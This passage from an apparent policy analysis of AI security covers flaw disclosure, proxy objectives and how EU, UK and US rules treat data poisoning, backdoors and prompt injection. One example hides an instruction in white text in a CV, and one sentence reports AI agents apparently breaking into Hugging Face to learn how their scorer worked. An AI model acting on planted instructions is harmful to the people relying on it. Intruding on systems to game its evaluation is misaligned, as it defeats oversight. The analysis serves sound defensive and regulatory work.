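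This is true of whole classes of weakness, but much less so of individual flaws. By 2025 most people in the field knew that language models might obey instructions hidden in emails, but they didn't know about the particular route into Microsoft's Copilot that became EchoLeak. Microsoft could close that route before anyone published it, without solving prompt injection, and the flaw received a CVE number like any other.

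Keeping defences secret would also make it harder to find out whether they work. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences. If the designers had kept their methods private, customers might still believe that almost no attack got through. The case for secrecy is strongest when a defence works and mainly benefits a government that would misuse it, but people outside that government may struggle to establish either fact.

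Comiter applies the same reasoning to weapons. Critics blamed the US National Security Agency for keeping secret a flaw called EternalBlue, which others later used in severe attacks. Comiter argues that choosing between secrecy and reporting is no longer a dilemma when a flaw has no patch and an enemy can already exploit it, because reporting it would protect nobody. But a company that knows which input fools its product can block that input, restrict what the product may do or warn its customers, even if it can't repair the model. An agency that keeps the input secret prevents all three. Comiter accepts that the usual fear of a weapon spreading applies if the enemy could not have developed the attack alone.

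Disclosure could be especially useful for flawed proxies. Suppose a researcher finds that a model used to rank grant applications gives an extra point to any application with bulleted lists. Under Musser and colleagues' definition, this is a vulnerability if applicants can exploit it to violate the funder's rules on fair assessment. The researcher could report it to the funder, which could change the model or add human reviewers before the next round. If the researcher published it first, applicants would start using bulleted lists. A company that classified the preference as a quality problem might have no procedure for receiving such a report in confidence.

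### Proxy objectives without an attacker

These texts provide a small test of the conjecture that policy writers analyse poisoning and evasion as security problems but put proxy objectives under safety or accidents, where they seldom discuss an attacker.

Rudner and Toner's report closely fits the second half of the conjecture. They distinguish between what a designer wants, the objective the designer writes down and what the system does. Someone who wants a robot to move a mug without breaking anything might reward it for keeping its distance from other objects and penalise it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. These rules are a proxy for careful handling, and the robot's behaviour may show where they fall short.

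Two of the examples come from large companies. Social media platforms trained their recommendation systems to keep people engaged, and the systems apparently learned to show extremist content and disinformation to users who found it engaging. Amazon built a tool that scored job applicants by their similarity to people the company had already hired, and the tool marked down CVs that contained words such as "women's".

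An outsider could exploit both. A propagandist could write posts to suit the engagement measure, and an applicant could write a CV resembling those of past recruits. But Rudner and Toner present the harms as results of bad design. The only malicious person in their brief is a hypothetical designer, whom they mention to show that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm.

Rudner and Toner leave out the attacker, which affects their account of the remedies. One remedy is to have the system learn from human demonstrations, which doesn't help when people can't do the task themselves. Another is to have it learn from human feedback. In one experiment, people chose which of two videos looked more like a backflip, and a simulated robot learned the movement from hundreds of these judgements. A third, inverse reward design, treats the written objective as one piece of evidence about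 what the designer wants, so the system acts more cautiously in unfamiliar situations. Rudner and Toner warn that these methods can be expensive or difficult to use and that the last two come with no guarantees.

Rudner and Toner don't mention that human feedback gives outsiders a new way to influence a system, which Rando and Tramèr and then Hillel and colleagues later exploited in experiments. A policymaker who followed the brief's advice might therefore replace a private, flawed objective with one that strangers could influence. Rudner and Toner recommend asking what objective a system has and what perverse behaviour that objective could encourage. A security reader would also ask who else can affect the score.

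The first half of the conjecture has a clear exception, because policy writers do sometimes discuss evasion as a safety problem. CSET's brief on adversarial examples is part of the same series on AI safety, and introduces them as a challenging type of input for systems that need to be reliable. Comiter does the reverse and uses an accident as evidence about attacks. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its AI failed to detect her. Comiter writes that the failure looked exactly as an attack would have, but admits it is unclear whether anything about the pedestrian's appearance caused it. The crash shows that such failures can kill, but it doesn't show that an attacker could cause one at will.

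No text in the table offers an equally clear exception for proxy objectives. Musser and colleagues come closest when they mention that malicious actors have tried to "manipulate recommender algorithms for decades". A recommender is trained on a proxy such as engagement, so this links attackers to a proxy, but they do not explain how the manipulation works or describe the proxy as flawed. Rudner and Toner had explained that flaw 16 months earlier. Together, the two accounts would provide most of an analysis. Musser and colleagues recommend that security researchers consult people who work on bias and robustness, which might help combine such accounts.

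The evidence for the conjecture is still weak. CSET published or co-published most of these texts, so the divide may partly reflect how one research centre organised its publications. But NIST's taxonomy, the Microsoft interviews and the Belfast review for the British government also cover only failures caused by an attacker. That limit is reasonable, since no document can cover everything, but it means an outsider's use of a flawed reward can be left out of both the security and the safety documents, unless a writer recognises it as a form of poisoning.

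### When a short list is enough

A good argument for listing weaknesses is that policymakers have little time and many risks to consider. In an article from CSET, Lohn complains that "there hasn't been enough policymaker attention on the risks of AI being hacked." A one-line entry in a list can begin to draw that attention. Comiter recommends "broad yet shallow" efforts to educate everyone who uses AI, with closer attention to uses such as policing, defence and self-driving cars. A small firm that uses AI to sort photographs would waste time on a briefing meant for an air force.

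Dempsey (2023), in *Addressing the Security Risks of AI*, insists that attacks on AI are not futuristic and that reasonable measures already exist. A security analyst in the Microsoft interviews had called such attacks "futuristic", and a short warning from a government could change that analyst's mind. Another passing mention would add little in Washington today, where federal documents already mention system security more often than any other risk.

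Short lists can also stay useful longer than explanations. The terms "poisoning" and "evasion" are as useful now as they were in 2019, but some of the detail around them has dated. Comiter, for instance, gave prominence to federated learning as an emerging method especially exposed to poisoning, while much of the later concern has been about text from the public web. A law or strategy that takes years to revise may be better off naming the weaknesses without explaining them.

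A list of known attacks is less useful than an explanation when a new attack appears. Neither Comiter's guide nor *Hacking AI* discusses prompt injection, but both explain that an attacker can control a model through its ordinary input without breaking into anything. A reader who understood this could have seen the danger of letting a language model read strangers' emails, without waiting for someone to add prompt injection to a list.

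Policy writers can also leave the detail to technical bodies, which have the expertise and can revise their documents more often. Fatima partly disagrees in *Safeguarding AI*, a primer for the R Street Institute, arguing that policymakers themselves must understand malicious attacks to support strong security measures. The two views are compatible if the policymaker knows enough to choose a priority and the technical body works out how to meet it.

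A report can leave the detail to other sources only if readers can find them. Comiter's guide uses the terms "AI attack" and "input attack". In Boston Global Forum's *Professor Christo Wilson comments on the report by Belfer Center* (2019), Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, called the guide "pretty decent" but pointed out that security researchers call the subject adversarial learning and that a search for "AI attack" would find nothing. Readers of the guide can manage without a search because it explains its terms, but readers of a report that only lists unfamiliar names would need one.

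If a policy report lists weaknesses and refers readers to a technical document for the explanation, that document must also cover the weaknesses listed. A ministry might warn about poisoning, adversarial examples and reward hacking, and refer readers to NIST's taxonomy. The taxonomy covers the first two at length, but not reward hacking that happens without an attacker.

A list of weaknesses is least useful when somebody has to choose between safeguards. Suppose a hospital reads that its new AI assistant may be vulnerable to "poisoning and adversarial attacks" and has money for one safeguard. It buys a detector that screens incoming messages. The detector may stop a careless attacker who sends strange text, but it does nothing about false medical claims the model learned during training, which can appear in its answers without any unusual input. Checking the assistant's answers against a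 medical database would have worked better for those. The list was accurate, but it didn't help the hospital tell which safeguard matched which weakness.

This choice depends most on the attacker's access, which lists tend to omit. The practitioners who told Grosse and colleagues that outsiders could not reach their data were at least considering access. A policy text can prompt readers to do the same without becoming a technical manual. For example, from the list entry "Data poisoning, by anyone whose text or ratings the developer trains on", a company with a public feedback button can see that the warning applies to it.

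## Laws, standards and official guidance

A law is harder for a company to ignore than a policy report on data poisoning, because a regulator may later ask the company to prove that it complied. The company then needs to know which weaknesses the law covers and how much protection it requires. Several official texts now mention poisoning and adversarial examples, but few give developers a way to check whether their protection is enough.

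### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, these systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws".

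Other provisions deal with failures that need no attacker:

| Failure | Part of the Act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental faults in training data | Article 10 | Use representative data with as few errors as possible |
| Poisoned data or pre-trained components | Article 15(5) | Take measures against them, where appropriate |
| Errors and faults in the system or its surroundings | Article 15(4) | Make the system as resilient as possible |
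| Adversarial examples | Article 15(5) | Take measures against them, where appropriate |
| A system that keeps learning from its own biased outputs | Article 15(4) | Remove the risk or reduce it as far as possible |
| A flawed proxy objective | Not named | Unclear |

The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. A system can be high-risk because of its purpose, such as hiring, education, policing or access to public services, or because it keeps a regulated product, such as a medical device, safe.

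An ordinary email assistant is neither, so Article 15 would not cover a flaw like EchoLeak in a general office product. It also does not apply directly to the stickers on stop signs, because the Act leaves cars to separate vehicle laws, which the EU intends to align with it. Article 15 therefore largely fails to cover two of the best-known kinds of attack on AI, even though it names them.

Suppose an employer uses a high-risk model to rank job applicants, and one applicant hides an instruction in white text telling the model to put them first. This input is designed to cause a mistake, so Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to take appropriate measures against it. Another applicant discovers that the model overrates CVs that resemble those of past recruits, and rewrites their own in the same style. The CV is true and the employer invited it, so it is unclear whether this applicant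 is an "unauthorised third party". The model's bias might count as a "model flaw", but Article 15 doesn't define the term. It is also unclear whether a user is an unauthorised third party if a company asks them to rate its chatbot and they give dishonest ratings.

Even where the article clearly applies, it sets no minimum standard. Providers must declare how accurate a system is and how they measured this. Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to give the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, but it sets no minimum either. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and tries to connect the legal terms to those used in machine-learning research. The connection matters because a company could meet a duty of "robustness"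 with tests on blurred photographs and still have a model that fails against an attacker.

### Later dates and older products

Article 15 does not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. This was mainly because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. The law firm White & Case says in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that the delay gives businesses more time but does not materially reduce the work.

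If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the deadline, it may keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A significant change to the design ends this exemption.

The regulation's exemption could discourage repairs, because a system loses it after a significant change. Suppose a company starts selling a recruitment model in November 2027, and a researcher finds a backdoor in it two years later. Removing the backdoor may require retraining on different data. If that counts as a significant change, the company must meet every requirement for high-risk systems, but if it leaves the model alone, the model stays exempt. The regulation does not specify whether retraining to fix a security flaw counts. Regulators could remove the problem by stating that it doesn't.

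The Omnibus also means that machinery no longer has to meet the Act's requirements directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Similar rules should therefore still cover a factory robot that misreads altered labels.

One change in the Omnibus may help developers find accidental flaws in training data. To check whether a model works equally well for different ethnic groups, a developer may need to know who belongs to which group, but European law restricts the use of such information. The Omnibus extends an existing permission to providers and users of systems that are not high-risk. They must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

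### The draft cybersecurity standard

European product laws often state a goal and leave the details to standards bodies. Companies that follow a harmonised standard get a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators assume they have met the legal requirements the standard covers, but only once the standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal. For the AI Act, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission reviews each standard before deciding whether to list it.

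The first such standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, or how a company organises its work. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible for it, announced its publication in July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It applies from 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on attacks, *prEN 18282* (2026), supports the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15 of the EU AI Act and follows its wording closely. It covers data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, with separate measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each. It also requires tests for poisoning and adversarial attacks, and has a clause on what testers should assume the attacker knows. That clause could matter a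 great deal, because defences that stopped nearly every attack on a fixed list have failed against attackers who studied the defences.

The draft's definitions fill some of the gaps in Article 15. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately because an adversarial example involves a small change to a normal input, which does not describe a malicious email. Its definition of data poisoning includes material that a system retrieves while answering a question, whereas Article 15 mentions only training data. A propaganda page that a chatbot finds through a live search could therefore count as poisoning. However, the clause on threats to generative AI takes up only about one of the draft's more than 50 pages, although many current products face prompt injection.

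A developer could use the draft to show that it had followed a sensible process, but would find it harder to show that its system was secure enough. The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate, but its acceptance criteria for tests fill less than a page, which is too short to set a limit for every attack and industry. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, providers may use another measure instead, as long as they justify the choice in writing. According to the draft, nobody can eliminate all the risks.

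These concessions accurately reflect the state of the defences, but they leave much to the provider's judgement. Two companies could make opposite choices about the same weakness and both document them properly.

National bodies collected comments on the draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, in 2026. Germany's DIN accepted them until 15 July (DIN, 2026). CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* listing gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. EN 18286 became applicable about three months after its adoption. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would become applicable in April 2027, more than seven months before the first deadline, but it may take longer because its draft covers harder technical questions.

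To speed up development, a temporary procedure in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) lets a standard skip the formal vote if its draft gets a positive response. Its writers then address the comments in the next version. If they use this procedure for the cybersecurity standard, the first version that companies follow could still contain a weak test that reviewers had pointed out.

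The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices, and a high-risk AI system that meets them can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. This applies only to requirements that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers. A declaration that covers only passwords and software updates should therefore not excuse a manufacturer from dealing with poisoned data.

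### Theft and manipulation of general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of the most advanced models must test them against attacks, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect them from intruders. Providers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* states that the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

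The code's security commitment is mostly about theft. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises it as protection against unauthorised release, access or theft. This is a reasonable priority, since a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards. The commitment would also help stop an intruder from replacing a model's parameters with a backdoored version. It would not protect against a stranger who plants text on a public website, because that person never accesses the company's computers.

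Manipulation of training data comes under the code's safety commitments instead. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists filtering and cleaning training data among the code's examples of safety measures. A filter that removes instructions for making weapons could also remove poisoned documents that contain them. It would probably miss the attack by Draganov and colleagues, in which ordinary short answers passed on a hidden preference for a country or religion. Such a preference might not count as a systemic risk.

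Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), companies recognise that appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the state of the art, and that they must keep assessing whether those measures work. This helps when a better defence becomes available, but where the best published defences fail against a determined attacker, a company can adopt the state of the art and still be easy to attack. The chapter also covers models, not the systems built from them, so it does not directly govern, for example, what an email assistant is allowed to do in a mailbox.

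### Advice from Britain and its allies

The British government chose a voluntary code for AI security. *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* proposed advice for all AI technologies in every sector, which a standards body would then develop further. The government published the code in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned it into a technical specification that April and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard covers email assistants, for example, but nobody has to follow it.

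The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) summarises provisions on AI cyber security and identifies which apply to developers and which to the organisations that operate a system. Both should design AI systems "to withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". This covers evasion and accidental brittleness but does not specify how much testing is enough.

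Under another provision, which is much easier to check, developers who train on public data should record where they got it, including the address of each web page and the time they collected it. If somebody later discovers that a website was poisoned, the developer can search the records to see whether the model was trained on it, although the records would not reveal poisoning that nobody has discovered.

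*AI Data Security*, which American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies published in May 2025, recommends cryptographic hashes for datasets. A developer can compare the hash of the downloaded data with the one the dataset's maker published to see whether the data has changed. This check would stop the expired-domain attack, but it would miss the poisoned comments that Graf and colleagues studied if the comments were already on the page when the maker computed the hash.

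Hashes cannot protect an assistant that reads email, because a malicious message arrives exactly as its sender wrote it, and no one can compute a hash for a stranger's message in advance. For AI agents, the useful record is what the software may do and who approved it. The US and allied agencies issued separate guidance on agents in spring 2026.

The provisions a developer can check most easily tend to cover the narrowest part of a problem. Matching hashes prove that a file is unchanged, and a complete log proves that the developer kept records. A promise that a model will withstand attacks covers much more but is hard to verify. An organisation buying AI could reasonably ask for both kinds of provision, as long as it doesn't treat complete records as proof that the model is secure.

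### The United States

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for AI in safety-critical and homeland security uses to be robust and able to warn of attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. It also recommends a centre for sharing information about threats to AI. The plan is for federal agencies and does not bind private developers, and it does not include a measure of robustness. A warning system might detect a sudden loss of accuracy but could miss a backdoor that has not yet been triggered.

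California's frontier AI law, SB 53, binds companies. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect the parameters of unreleased models from unauthorised modification or transfer. Such protections could stop an employee from installing a backdoored copy, but they would not prevent someone from poisoning the data that an honest employee uses to train the model.

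The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A poisoned model that gives thousands of patients slightly worse advice may never meet that definition. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on severe harm from the largest developers' models, so neither law sets general security requirements for the many firms that build products on those models.

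SB 53 covers proxy objectives only indirectly, by requiring companies to describe how they manage the risk that a model used internally will get around their oversight. This requirement might cover a model that attacks other computers to learn how its scorer works, as OpenAI's agents seem to have done when they broke into Hugging Face, but it would not cover a recommendation system that any advertiser can manipulate. A developer can verify that it has published the required framework, but it cannot learn from the law whether the measures in that framework would work.

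### Reporting flaws in models

A flaw in an AI product can get a public identifier, as EchoLeak did, but a weakness in a model's behaviour is still hard to catalogue. Catalogues list flaws as present or absent in a given version, which doesn't suit a prompt that works once in 200 attempts. CVSS, the common severity score, also has no field for an attack's success rate.

The largest legal change since 2025 comes from the Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. They must give more detail within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or another way to reduce the harm. The option of reducing the harm without a fix suits AI, because a company may be able to restrict what a model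 can do long before it can repair it.

The duty starts only when there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited the flaw, so it does not cover attacks that victims mistake for ordinary errors. If a researcher finds a flaw before any criminal does, they still depend mostly on the company's own procedure for receiving reports.

### What to require when no defence is reliable

Lawmakers can require a result, a test or a limit on what the system may do. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act mainly requires a result, since high-risk systems "shall be resilient" to attack. Requiring a result lets companies choose their methods, and the rule does not go out of date when a new attack appears. It also addresses the public's concern about whether attacks succeed.

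Nobody can guarantee the required resilience, so few systems that accept text from strangers could be sold if the requirement were read strictly. A loose reading would let companies treat whatever they can defend afterwards as "appropriate" resilience, and honest companies would not know whether they comply until a regulator or a court decides. A numerical limit on the attack success rate would be clearer, but whether a system met it would depend on the attacks used in testing. MetaSecAlign, for example, would have passed a 5% limit with the original fixed attacks and failed badly with the adaptive ones.

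Rules that require testing are easier to enforce, because a company can produce the results. Statistics can even tell it how many tests it needs. If an attack works with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an attack's true success rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no success in 300 attempts is about 5%. A company that sees none in 300 attempts can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But this holds only for attacks like the ones it tried, and a real attacker will look for a different kind. A good testing rule would require testers who know the defence, have time to adapt to it and gain nothing from a pass. Small companies may struggle to pay for such testers.

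Limits on use could forbid an assistant from sending money or deleting files without a person's approval, or bar a model from tasks where a single deception would be disastrous. Such limits have the same drawbacks in law as they do when a developer builds them into the software, and a legal list of forbidden actions may also soon look too strict or too lax.

The Omnibus introduces a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. A provider whose system was not designed for this can still break the law if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Union considers safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the result or make it sufficiently unlikely, taking into account foreseeable ways of getting round them. The provider must also correct misuse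 that it observes or learns about from reports.

This test requires evidence that the safeguards work, but not that they are perfect, and it still applies after the product is on sale. It would transfer fairly well to prompt injection, where companies learn of new attacks every month, but would be harder to apply to data poisoning, because a backdoor may cause no observable misuse until the attacker uses it.

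The best choice depends on what a successful attack could do. If the damage would be severe and hard to reverse, a limit on the system's powers is the safest rule, because it still works when testing misses a flaw. If people can easily notice and correct mistakes, adaptive testing and a duty to fix reported flaws should usually be enough. A hiring model falls between these cases, because a rejected applicant may never learn that someone else's hidden instruction moved them down the list. A regulator could require the employer to have people review a random sample of rejected applications, which might reveal manipulation that the model and its tests missed.
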